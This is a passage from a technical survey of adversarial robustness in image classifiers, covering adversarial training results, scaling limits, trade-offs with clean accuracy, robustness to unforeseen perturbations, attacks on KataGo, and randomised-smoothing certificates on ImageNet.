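| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% | AutoAttack |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% | AutoAttack |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.8% | 75.0% | AutoAttack |

AutoAttack is stronger than 20-step PGD, so the progress since 2019 is probably somewhat greater than the table suggests.

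To measure how much the generated images helped, Wu and colleagues trained one transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images. With real images alone, it had 56.9% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD and 77.2% clean accuracy. With 90% generated images, it had 73.8% and 94.4%, and with generated images alone, 73.6% and 94.4%. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because they didn't stop training early, and robust over-fitting would have done the most harm to the network trained on only the 50,000 real images.

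Bartoldson and colleagues found that better generated images gave a lower loss for the same amount of computation. They measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated images resemble real ones more closely. They varied FID from 35.5 to about 1.7, mainly by changing how many denoising steps the generator took.

A larger model helps only if it is trained enough. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the 2023 record-holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, they trained a network with 79 million weights on more images and reached 71.59%, about one point higher. They reached 73.71% by training a larger network for much longer, on 500 million images, so the extra computation added about two points.

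The transformers also did better with longer training. The smaller of the two reached 71.31% after 2,000 passes and 72.52% after 6,000, which beat the larger one's 72.17% after 2,000. The larger one reached 74.97%, the highest of these results, after 10,000 passes. A pass here is a fixed number of images rather than one trip through all the generated data.

### ImageNet

ImageNet is harder than CIFAR-10, even at its usual, smaller budget of 4/255, because its photographs are larger and fall into 1,000 classes instead of ten. The most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's survey, MeanSparse applied to the large transformer Swin-L, has 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% clean accuracy. The survey's 30 ImageNet models average 46.69% robust accuracy.

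*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives AutoAttack figures for four ImageNet models on a sample of 1,000 images. Robust accuracy was 62.3% for a Swin-L model without MeanSparse, 60.1% for ConvNeXt-L, 49.7% for ViT-B/16 and 42.2% for ResNet-101. The margin of error for 1,000 images is about three points, so these figures cannot show whether MeanSparse helped. The training schedules also differed, so architecture may not explain the whole gap between the best and worst models.

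All four models trained against only three PGD steps per image, which Bartoldson and colleagues calculate triples the compute of ordinary training. Extra data has played a much smaller part on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. In Bunzel's survey, only one of the 30 ImageNet models used it, compared with about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255.

### A scaling law with a ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far more data and computation could take CIFAR-10 models. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula to the results:

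loss = A / N^p + B / D^q + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first fraction shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the data grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. The researchers let B and E depend on image quality, multiplying each by (1 + FID) raised to a fitted power. The formula also predicted the loss well on two generated datasets that they had left out of the fitting.

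When the generated images are good, the formula implies that the network and the dataset are best increased at about the same rate, so ten times as much computation is best spent on roughly three times as many weights and three times as many images. With the poorest generator, a simpler fit implied that more of the extra computation was best spent on a larger network, because additional bad images help less.

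The formula, converted from loss to accuracy, predicts a ceiling of about 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Getting close to that ceiling would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would keep 25,000 of the leading graphics processors busy for about 3,000 years. Their best model took a little over 10²¹ operations, roughly a billionth as many.

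Extrapolating over such a range is very uncertain. The formula includes a constant E, so it assumes that the loss levels off somewhere, and the data determine only where. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simpler curve without a floor. For one of their best generators, this curve predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, already below the 0.56 at which the main formula levels off. All the networks were WideResNets, and other designs may scale differently. The ceiling would be more convincing if independent evidence pointed to the same figure.

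### Attacked images that people misclassify

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for that evidence by testing people. AutoAttack had fooled their best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence in each answer as high or low. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, did the same task. The three people later classified the unaltered versions.

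On average, the three people were about 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals. If they had correctly classified all 7,371 images on which the attack failed, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the class on their label. Some had become ambiguous. Another 39% seemed to show a different class, and most raters made the same mistake as the network. An attack can apparently turn a small picture of a horse into a picture of something else while changing each pixel by no more than 8/255. If so, this budget violates the test's basic assumption that no permitted change alters what the picture shows.

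Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. These images account for just over a quarter of its errors under attack. In the other 1,902 errors, the correct class was still recognisable by the study's standard.

The human figure is a rough estimate, because the raters were few and all worked on the project. Their scores imply that they misclassified more than a tenth of these images before any attack, so some of their errors came from images that were already hard. The attack was designed to fool the network, not the raters, so 90.46% does not measure how robust people are. The agreement between the human figure and the formula's ceiling may be a coincidence. The finding that some test images are invalid is stronger, because anyone can inspect the images.

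Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that the attacks used in training can also produce invalid images. The network then learns to give the original label to a picture that now shows something else.

If robust networks and people make some of the same mistakes, they might also classify images in similar ways. To test this, Reznik and colleagues took each pair of their four robust ImageNet models and searched an image generator's inputs for pictures that one model confidently assigned to one class, such as a lion, and the other to a different class, such as a race car. Ten people judged each of the 1,008 resulting images by choosing between the two classes.

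On the images built around a given model, its answers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. The majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The models' scores are weaker evidence against them than they seem, because two models give opposing answers on each image and a person can agree with only one, so the average across the four models has to be about 50%. One model could still have matched people much more often than the others, but none did.

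Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust of these 17 models agreed with people more.

The two studies are compatible because they examined different kinds of images. Bartoldson and colleagues used images within 8/255 of a real photograph, where attacks on a robust network sometimes also change what people see. Reznik and colleagues used generated images that need not be close to any photograph, and adversarial training does not directly constrain a model's answers there. They also searched for disagreement, so their percentages do not apply to ordinary photographs. Overlapping mistakes near the test images are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned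 human categories.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy, but seldom the accuracy the same network would reach with ordinary training. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 models from RobustBench with that of the best standard model for each dataset, and with that of a standard model of the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

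| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Behind the best standard model | Behind a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The comparison with a similar architecture better measures how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy, because the best standard models often have other advantages. It is still approximate, because for about half the models Bunzel could not find a standard result for the exact architecture and used a related one. On CIFAR-100, counting only exact matches reduces the average shortfall from 17.5 points to 14.0. The standard figures also come from separate papers with different training recipes.

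Researchers disagree about whether improving robustness must reduce clean accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras and colleagues used a simplified mathematical example to argue that it must. Zhang and colleagues constructed another example, in which each input is a number between 0 and 1 and the correct class alternates between strips of width ε. A classifier that follows this pattern exactly has 100% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is zero because an attacker who can move any input by ε can always push it into the next strip. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere scores 50% on both measures, and no classifier has higher robust accuracy.

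However, the attacker's change in this example alters the correct class as well as the classifier's answer, so the accurate classifier counts as wrong only because the test keeps the old label. The example proves that a conflict is inevitable when the budget is large enough to change what an input is. The invalid images suggest that this happens for some CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255, but most of the pictures that fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best model were still recognisable.

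Pang and colleagues replied along these lines in their 2022 paper *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*. Others have tried to reduce the loss of accuracy in practice. In Bunzel's ℓ∞ results, a system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one comes closest to the best standard CIFAR-10 model, falling 4.3 points short.

Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that much of the early loss of clean accuracy came from too little data and training. Adversarial training reduced the 2017 network's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. Wu and colleagues' transformer has 95.8% clean accuracy, slightly more than the 2017 network had with ordinary training, and is far more robust. Raising β also has a different effect when data are plentiful. With 50 million generated images, raising it from 3 to 6 lowered both the smaller transformer's clean accuracy, from 94.4% to 93.1%,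 and its robust accuracy, from 71.3% to 70.7%.

Robust models are still less accurate than standard ones on unperturbed images. The best standard CIFAR-10 model reaches 99.5%, 3.7 points above the transformer. On ImageNet, the most robust model trails the best standard one by 12.2 points.

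## Adversarially trained models facing new perturbations and new data

The leading models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were trained to resist one kind of perturbation within one budget, and were tested on images from the same collection as their training images. How much of their robustness remains in a new setting depends on whether the kind of perturbation, the budget or the source of the test images has changed.

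### Conflicts between norms

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for one simple classification problem, no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations. A small ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker change every input feature slightly. An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so an attacker can change a few features a lot.

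Each example in the problem belongs to class +1 or class −1 and has one strong input and many weak ones. The strong input usually equals the class label. Each weak input is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean very slightly above zero for class +1 or below zero for class −1. Suppose there are 10,000 weak inputs and each mean is 0.02 from zero. For an example of class +1, their sum has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time.

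An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.04 can lower every weak input by 0.04, moving their typical total from 200 to −200, but can hardly affect the strong input. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong input from +1 to −1, but using that budget on the weak inputs would only lower their total from 200 to 198. A classifier therefore resists only the ℓ∞ attacker if it relies on the strong input, and only the ℓ1 attacker if it relies on the weak inputs.

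Using both kinds of input does not help. After the ℓ∞ attack, an example of class +1 typically has a strong input of +1 and weak inputs that lean towards −1. After the ℓ1 attack, an example of class −1 looks exactly the same. Any answer the classifier gives is wrong for one of them, so its average error across the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than that of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

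Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for ℓ∞ changes and small rotations or shifts. Photographs are far more complicated than this problem, so the proofs do not show how severe the conflict is in practice. Tramèr and Boneh therefore trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacking each training image in several ways and training on the most damaging result. This usually added 5–10% to the error rate, compared with networks trained on each attack alone.

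Training on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together gave a much worse result on MNIST. Other researchers had already trained separate networks that resisted each type of attack, but the network trained on all three had only 52% accuracy. While learning to resist ℓ∞ attacks, it had also learned to mask its gradients from ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Those attacks then failed during training and did little to improve the network, much as with k-winners-take-all. Attacks that need no gradients revealed the masking. Adversarial training can therefore produce masked gradients even when nobody designed the model to have them.

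An attacker can also mix perturbations. Tramèr and Boneh found that a weaker ℓ∞ change combined with a smaller rotation can do more damage than either one at full strength. Mixing changes from two norms gave no such advantage on CIFAR-10. A model that resists each type of perturbation alone may still fail against some combinations.

### Attacks the defender did not foresee

A defender can at least train on the attacks they know about. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested how well that protects against other attacks. They trained 48 models on 100 of the ImageNet classes, using eight kinds of attack, and proposed a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. It tests models on six attacks that the defender should not have used in training:

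- ℓ1 changes to the pixels.
- Elastic, which warps the image.
- JPEG, which alters the image in its compressed form.
- Fog, which covers the image with artificial fog.
- Snow, which adds artificial snowflakes.
- Gabor, which overlays a striped texture.

Most of these attacks adjust something other than individual pixels. In the Snow attack, for example, the attacker uses gradients to choose the intensity and direction of the flakes. Light snow chosen this way caused more errors than heavy random snow.

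Kang and colleagues scored each model's resistance to an attack relative to that of models trained against that attack, because some attacks are harder to resist than others. They added up the model's accuracy at six strengths of the attack, divided the sum by the total of the best accuracies that training on that attack had achieved at those strengths, and multiplied by 100. Testing at several strengths matters because one model trained on ℓ2 attacks seemed to resist weak warping but failed when the warping was stronger.

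The table gives results for one architecture, ResNet-50.

| Training attack and budget | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Average score on the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
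| ℓ2, 2400/255 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

ℓ∞ training at 4/255 tripled the average score on the six other attacks, so Kang and colleagues' conclusion that existing defences give little robustness to unforeseen attacks is somewhat too harsh. Raising the training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowered the average on the other attacks by almost 5. Anyone choosing between those two models by ℓ∞ robustness alone would pick the one that does worse on everything else in the table, including unaltered images.

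Training on ℓ2 attacks gave the best average, 50.7, which is still only about half of what training on each attack directly achieved.

### Training on several norms

Defenders can train against attacks in more than one norm. With two norms, attacking every training image once per norm roughly doubles the computation needed for the attacks, though some methods avoid this by picking a norm at random. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of training on multiple norms, using CIFAR-10 and a small network, ResNet-18. The simplest averages the losses from the two attacks. Another, multi steepest descent (MSD), chooses between the norms at each step of a single attack.

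Wang and colleagues' method, Generalist, trains a separate copy of the network for each norm. It keeps a running average of the copies' weights and, later in training, periodically resets every copy to that average. The final model is the averaged network, so it is no larger than an ordinary one. A three-copy version also trains one copy on unaltered images.

The two attack columns below give accuracy under AutoAttack. The last column gives accuracy at the highest severity level of CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with blur, noise and other common corruptions.

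| Training method | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.3% | 44.4% | 57.0% | 75.2% |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2, averaged losses | 85.6% | 39.5% | 61.3% | 74.0% |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2, MSD | 82.9% | 46.1% | 59.0% | 45.8% |
| Generalist, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 86.9% | 46.2% | 65.1% | 76.4% |
| Generalist, ℓ∞, ℓ2 and unaltered | 88.0% | 43.2% | 63.4% | 77.8% |

Averaging the losses raised ℓ2 accuracy by 4.3 points and lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 4.9 points. MSD and the two-norm version of Generalist did better than ℓ∞ training on both norms, so at these budgets the conflict that Tramèr and Boneh described does not force a fixed loss of accuracy. Some of Generalist's gain probably comes from averaging weights rather than from training on the second norm, because a version trained only on ℓ∞ attacks and unaltered images also beat plain ℓ∞ training, reaching 46.1% under ℓ∞ and 58.1%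 under ℓ2.

Wang and colleagues summarise robustness to both norms by averaging the two accuracies, which gives 55.7% for the two-norm Generalist. If an attacker can pick the more effective norm for each image, accuracy is at most 46.2%, the lower of the two figures.

### New images

CIFAR-10-C tests how a model copes with distribution shift alone, without adversarial attacks. The accuracy of the network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks fell from 84.3% to 75.2%. Wang and colleagues give no figure for a network trained without adversarial examples, so their results do not show whether adversarial training helped or hurt.

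There is reason to doubt MSD's 45.8%, which would be a serious warning about training on several norms if correct. On a second test set with milder, gradually changing corruptions, the small MSD network scored 48.0% and a larger one 85.8%, although their clean accuracies differed by only about three points.

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 models on ImageNet, both under attack and on shifted data. Among models with the same architecture, those more robust to attacks tended to be less robust to natural changes in the data. Pre-training on more data or with self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled images, improved robustness to natural changes. Adversarial training improved robustness to attacks, especially in transformers. The choice of model might therefore depend on whether a buyer expects attacks or natural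 changes such as bad weather.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) provides evidence, for small datasets, on whether results on one test predict results on others, which would let a developer choose a model using a single benchmark. The researchers used adversarial training to adapt 40 pre-trained networks to six tasks, such as recognising aircraft, flowers and types of land in satellite images. They used two training losses and three training schedules, for a total of 1,440 combinations. Training used only ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. The tests covered unaltered images, ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and 11 common corruptions.

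With the longest schedule, models that ranked high on one test generally ranked high on the others. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. It was 0.85 for large networks but only 0.61 for small ones, so a single benchmark is a less reliable guide to small models. The calculation ignores the sign of each correlation, so it could overstate the agreement. Rank correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy the models lose, because they can all get much worse and keep the same order.

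The best combination used ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, with ordinary supervised pre-training on a large set of labelled images. Its accuracy averaged about 66% across the five kinds of test and six tasks. Convolutional networks did better than transformers in these fine-tuning experiments, whereas transformers gained the most from adversarial training in the ImageNet comparison. These results need not conflict, because the fine-tuning experiments used little data and no network with more than about 90 million weights.

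Adversarial pre-training helped most when later training was limited. Adversarially pre-trained networks took the top three places when the researchers adapted only the final layer or made five passes through the data. When they trained all the weights for 50 passes, the best of these networks came ninth out of 80. Developers who can train this extensively may therefore gain little from adversarial pre-training.

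Extra pre-training data may also help less than it appears to. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models, nearly all with ordinary training, on random colour changes, geometric masks, pasted objects, common corruptions and artistic versions of ImageNet classes. Models trained on ten times as much data had an error rate on altered images about 3.2 points lower, counting only images whose originals they classified correctly. But models trained on more data also tend to be larger. With the two factors separated, ten times as much data was associated with an error rate only 0.46 points lower, while ten times as many weights was associated with a rate 12.5 points lower.

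Data quality also seems to matter. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest error rate, 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did not match it. None of these alterations used the model's gradients, so the results show how models cope with unusual images, not how they would fare against PGD.

Zimmerli and colleagues also trained three ResNet-50 models on images partly covered by coloured geometric masks. The models coped with masks of new shapes, sizes and angles, but not with masks in new colours. As with the results for norms and unforeseen attacks, training helped with some variations on the training perturbation but not with others that people would consider equally minor. Six people who took a similar test with one kind of mask stayed above 93% accuracy even at the highest opacity.

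### Deepfake and intrusion detectors

Attackers may alter inputs that already differ from a deployed system's training data. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) tested this combination on five detectors that classify images of faces as real or fake. They trained all five on the FaceForensics++ dataset, then attacked images from it and from Celeb-DF-V2, whose fakes come from a face-swapping method absent from the training data.

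The attacks were PGD, the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and FPBA, which also alters an image's frequency patterns and targets detectors of this kind. The ℓ∞ budget was 9/255. The attacker built each attack on an undefended detector, with either the same architecture as the target or a different one. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that the target misclassified, averaged over detectors and attacks.

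| Attacks used in training | Familiar data, same architecture | Familiar data, different architecture | New data, same architecture | New data, different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| PGD | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| FPBA | 28.6 | 44.3 | 47.5 | 51.7 |
| All three | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| All three, built on all five detectors | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

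Training on all three attacks almost eliminated errors on familiar data when the architectures matched, but on new data it left the detectors slightly worse than undefended ones. FPBA training reduced errors in all four settings, though the detectors still misclassified about half of the attacked images on new data.

The percentages for new data include images that a detector would have misclassified without an attack, and all the detectors were worse at separating real from fake images in Celeb-DF-V2. However, adversarial training slightly improved that ability on unaltered images, so generally weaker detection probably does not explain why adversarial training made attacks more successful.

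More likely, the detectors learned to recognise traces of particular attacks. After PGD training, they misclassified at most 0.3% of PGD images from the familiar dataset, but between 7% and 43% of FGSM images. FGSM is normally the weaker attack, and both attacks had the same budget, so a detector robust to every change within that budget would have resisted both. Serrano and colleagues also suspect over-fitting to the attacks.

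Their training method may have encouraged it. They added a fixed set of attacked images to the training data, making up 20% of the total, while Mądry and colleagues generated a new attack on every image each time it was used in training. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against Mądry and colleagues' method than against adding old adversarial examples to a dataset. It also overstates the protection on familiar data, because no attacker used the gradients of a defended detector, so even the 1.1% figure does not come from an adaptive attack.

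Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, found similarly uneven protection in network-intrusion detectors, which classify records of network traffic as normal or malicious. She built eight attacks on one substitute neural network and tested them on 15 models. An attack succeeded if the model labelled an altered malicious record as normal. Training on attacked records reduced the average success rate from 56% to 25%, though the abstract gives the starting rate as 41%.

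The benefit of adversarial training depended on the attack. PGD succeeded 5% of the time against adversarially trained models, compared with 98% against an ensemble of ordinary models. But CW∞, an attack that searches for small ℓ∞ changes, succeeded more often against the adversarially trained models (39%) than against the ensemble (9%).

Combining adversarial training with an ensemble reduced the attacks' average success rate to 3%, but all eight attacks had also appeared in training. Alatawi had labelled the attacked training records as a separate class, "adversarial", and another of her models could identify with 97% accuracy which attack had produced a record, so the attacks evidently leave recognisable traces. A detector could reach 3% by learning those traces, which a new attack might not leave. The attacks also altered summary statistics of the traffic rather than the packets themselves,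 so some altered records may describe traffic that nobody could send.

### Opponents who keep searching

All these tests use attacks that the researchers fixed in advance. The attackers of KataGo, by contrast, kept looking for new weaknesses. KataGo plays the board game Go at a superhuman level and learns mainly by playing against itself. In 2022, researchers trained an adversary that beat it with a cyclic attack, which exploits KataGo's tendency to misjudge groups of stones that form a loop.

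*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes how KataGo's developers responded to the attack with a form of adversarial training. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack. They added more positions as online players found new versions of it, and the share of such games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

The researchers then trained new adversaries against the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023. One won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, a measure of how much it searches before playing. This adversary led KataGo to give away two stones again and again, instead of using a cyclic attack. The new attack weakened faster than cyclic attacks as KataGo searched more. Other new adversaries beat a stronger network from May 2024, and a human expert could reproduce the attacks.

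This result may not carry over to image classifiers, because a Go adversary has no perturbation budget. It can play any legal move and, over many moves, steer the game into positions that KataGo has rarely seen. A classifier trained with PGD faces a much narrower set of changes, and the training attack searches that set again each time an image is used. KataGo's developers mostly added examples of a known attack. In that respect their defence was closer to the training of the deepfake and intrusion detectors, and the result is stronger evidence against relying on known attacks than against adversarial training within a fixed budget.

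KataGo still lost most of its games to an opponent that could search for a new weakness, even though Go should in other ways be easier to defend than image classification. Go's fixed rules always determine the winner, so a loss cannot result from an ambiguous label, as some errors on CIFAR-10 do. KataGo can also use more computation on a difficult position, while an ordinary classifier uses the same amount for every image.

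## Randomised smoothing: a statistical certificate for ImageNet classifiers

Adversarial training produces no certificates, and methods that derive certificates from a network's weights could not scale to networks large enough for ImageNet. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's predictions on many noisy copies of an image, so the size of the network matters much less. Two other groups had proved weaker guarantees for this procedure before Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the one that later researchers use, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

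### The smoothed classifier

The method starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier. To classify an image x, the defender adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on the result, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f predicts most often.

Let pA be the probability that f predicts the most common class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer after any change to x whose ℓ2 norm is below

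R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. It gives 0 for 50%, 2.33 for 99% and −2.33 for 1%. The guarantee still holds if the defender knows only a lower bound on pA and an upper bound on pB.

For example, if σ is 0.5, pA is at least 0.99 and pB is at most 0.01, then R is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one value from its minimum to its maximum and stay within R. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and an attacker who changed them all equally could change each by only 0.003, about three-quarters of one brightness step of 1/255. The typical ℓ2 norm of the noise in this example is 194, more than 160 times R.

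### Why the bound holds

The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x. If an attacker changes x by δ, the cloud moves by δ and keeps its shape. When δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the fraction of copies that f assigns to each class cannot change much.

To find the exact limit, Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst possible base classifier, which gives class A a share pA of the votes on the first cloud and as few votes as possible on the second. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two distributions apart, shows that this classifier predicts A on the points that are most likely under the first cloud relative to the second, and another class everywhere else. For two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, this relative likelihood depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst classifier's boundary is flat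 and perpendicular to δ.

If pA is 0.99, this flat boundary lies 2.33σ from x. A change of length ‖δ‖ towards it lowers A's share of the votes to Φ(2.33 − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a probability. With σ at 0.5, a change of length 0.5 lowers A's share from 99% to 91% and raises the runner-up's from 1% to at most 9%. A change of length 1.0 lowers A's share to 63% and raises the runner-up's to at most 37%. The two shares meet at 50% when the length reaches 1.16. Any other base classifier with the same vote shares at x, whatever its architecture, gives A at least as large a share after a change of the same length.

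The certificate is exact for a two-class linear model because the worst case is linear. In the cat-and-dog model with 1,000 inputs, the total is 0.2, and the smallest change that brings it to zero has an ℓ2 norm of 0.63. Noise with σ = 0.5 gives the total a standard deviation of 0.158, so the model still outputs "cat" 89.7% of the time, and the formula also gives a radius of 0.63. For other models, the certificate can be much too cautious. Cohen and colleagues constructed a base classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer for every input, but the formula certifies a radius close to zero.

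### Estimating the vote shares

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as A.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A. Reusing the first batch would bias the count, because A was chosen for doing well in it.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence.
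4. If the bound is above one half, use one minus the bound as the upper limit on pB. The formula then simplifies to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA). Otherwise, abstain.

If A wins 99,100 of the 100,000 votes, the lower bound is just over 99%. The certificate is statistical, and the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g is not robust.

Sampling also limits the radius R. Even if all 100,000 votes go to A, the lower bound on pA is 99.993%, and R cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Cohen and colleagues give the limit as roughly 4σ, but by their own formula a radius of 4σ would require about 218,000 unanimous votes. A million votes would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ.

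A defender who wants a prediction without a certificate can use far fewer noisy copies of the image. The procedure then returns the leading class only if its lead is too large to be chance, and otherwise abstains. On ImageNet with σ at 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can force the procedure to abstain by moving an image to just inside its certified radius, where the leading class may have barely more than half of the votes.

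Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that discarding the noisy copies on which the network is unsure, and counting votes only among the rest, can make a certificate false. Suppose a filter discards nine copies in ten, and class A wins 90% of the remaining votes. With σ at 0.5, putting 0.9 and 0.1 into the formula gives a radius of 0.64. But A has won only 9% of all the copies and the other classes 1%, which supports a radius of 0.25.

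The proof compares how often one fixed set of noisy images occurs in each cloud. When the cloud moves, the fraction of copies that pass the filter can change too, and a percentage based only on the passing copies ignores this. Khilji and colleagues tested a published filter and found that labels changed inside radii calculated from that percentage. Counting the discarded copies in the total makes the certificate valid again without changing the classifier's answers.

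### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

A smoothed classifier is useful only if its base classifier recognises objects under heavy noise, which ordinary networks seldom do. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-50 on noisy images. With a noise level of σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier had 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5.

In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The smoothing proof holds for any base classifier, so the denoiser and classifier together can serve as the base classifier. Salman and colleagues trained their own denoisers, which reached only 33% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a public diffusion model as the denoiser and paired it with a public classifier, without training either.

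A diffusion model learns to recover an image from a mixture of √α parts image and √(1 − α) parts noise, where a smaller α means more noise. The defender finds the α that matches the chosen noise level σ, using σ² = (1 − α)/α. On the diffusion model's pixel scale, a σ of 1 corresponds to an α of 0.5. The defender then adds the noise to the image, multiplies the result by √α, runs the denoiser once and classifies the output.

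Diffusion models normally remove noise in hundreds of steps, but Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate on images denoised in a single step. They suggest that the first step uses all the available information about the original image, and that later steps can only lose some of it, because each adds a little new noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also reports that extra denoising steps lower clean accuracy on ImageNet.

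The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at five ℓ2 radii, with the same model's clean accuracy in brackets, both as percentages. Each entry uses the noise level that worked best at that radius, so a row describes several models. DRT is a 2021 method that trains its own base classifier.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49 (67) | 37 (57) | 29 (57) | 19 (44) | 12 (44) |
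| Denoised smoothing, 2020 | 33 (60) | 14 (38) | 6 (38) | – | – |
| DRT, 2021 | 46.8 (52.2) | 44.4 (55.2) | 39.8 (49.8) | 30.4 (49.8) | 23.4 (49.8) |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1 (82.8) | 54.3 (77.1) | 38.1 (77.1) | 29.5 (60.0) | 13.1 (60.0) |

The 44% clean accuracy at radius 2.0 in the first row comes from Carlini and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues printed 57%, but that is the figure for σ = 0.5, and 100,000 samples cannot certify a radius of 2.0 at that noise level.

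At a radius of 0.5, the diffusion denoiser beat the best earlier method by 14 points. Some of the gain probably comes from better components. Carlini and colleagues' classifier had 305 million weights and 88.6% accuracy on images without noise, and their method used extra training data that the earlier methods had not.

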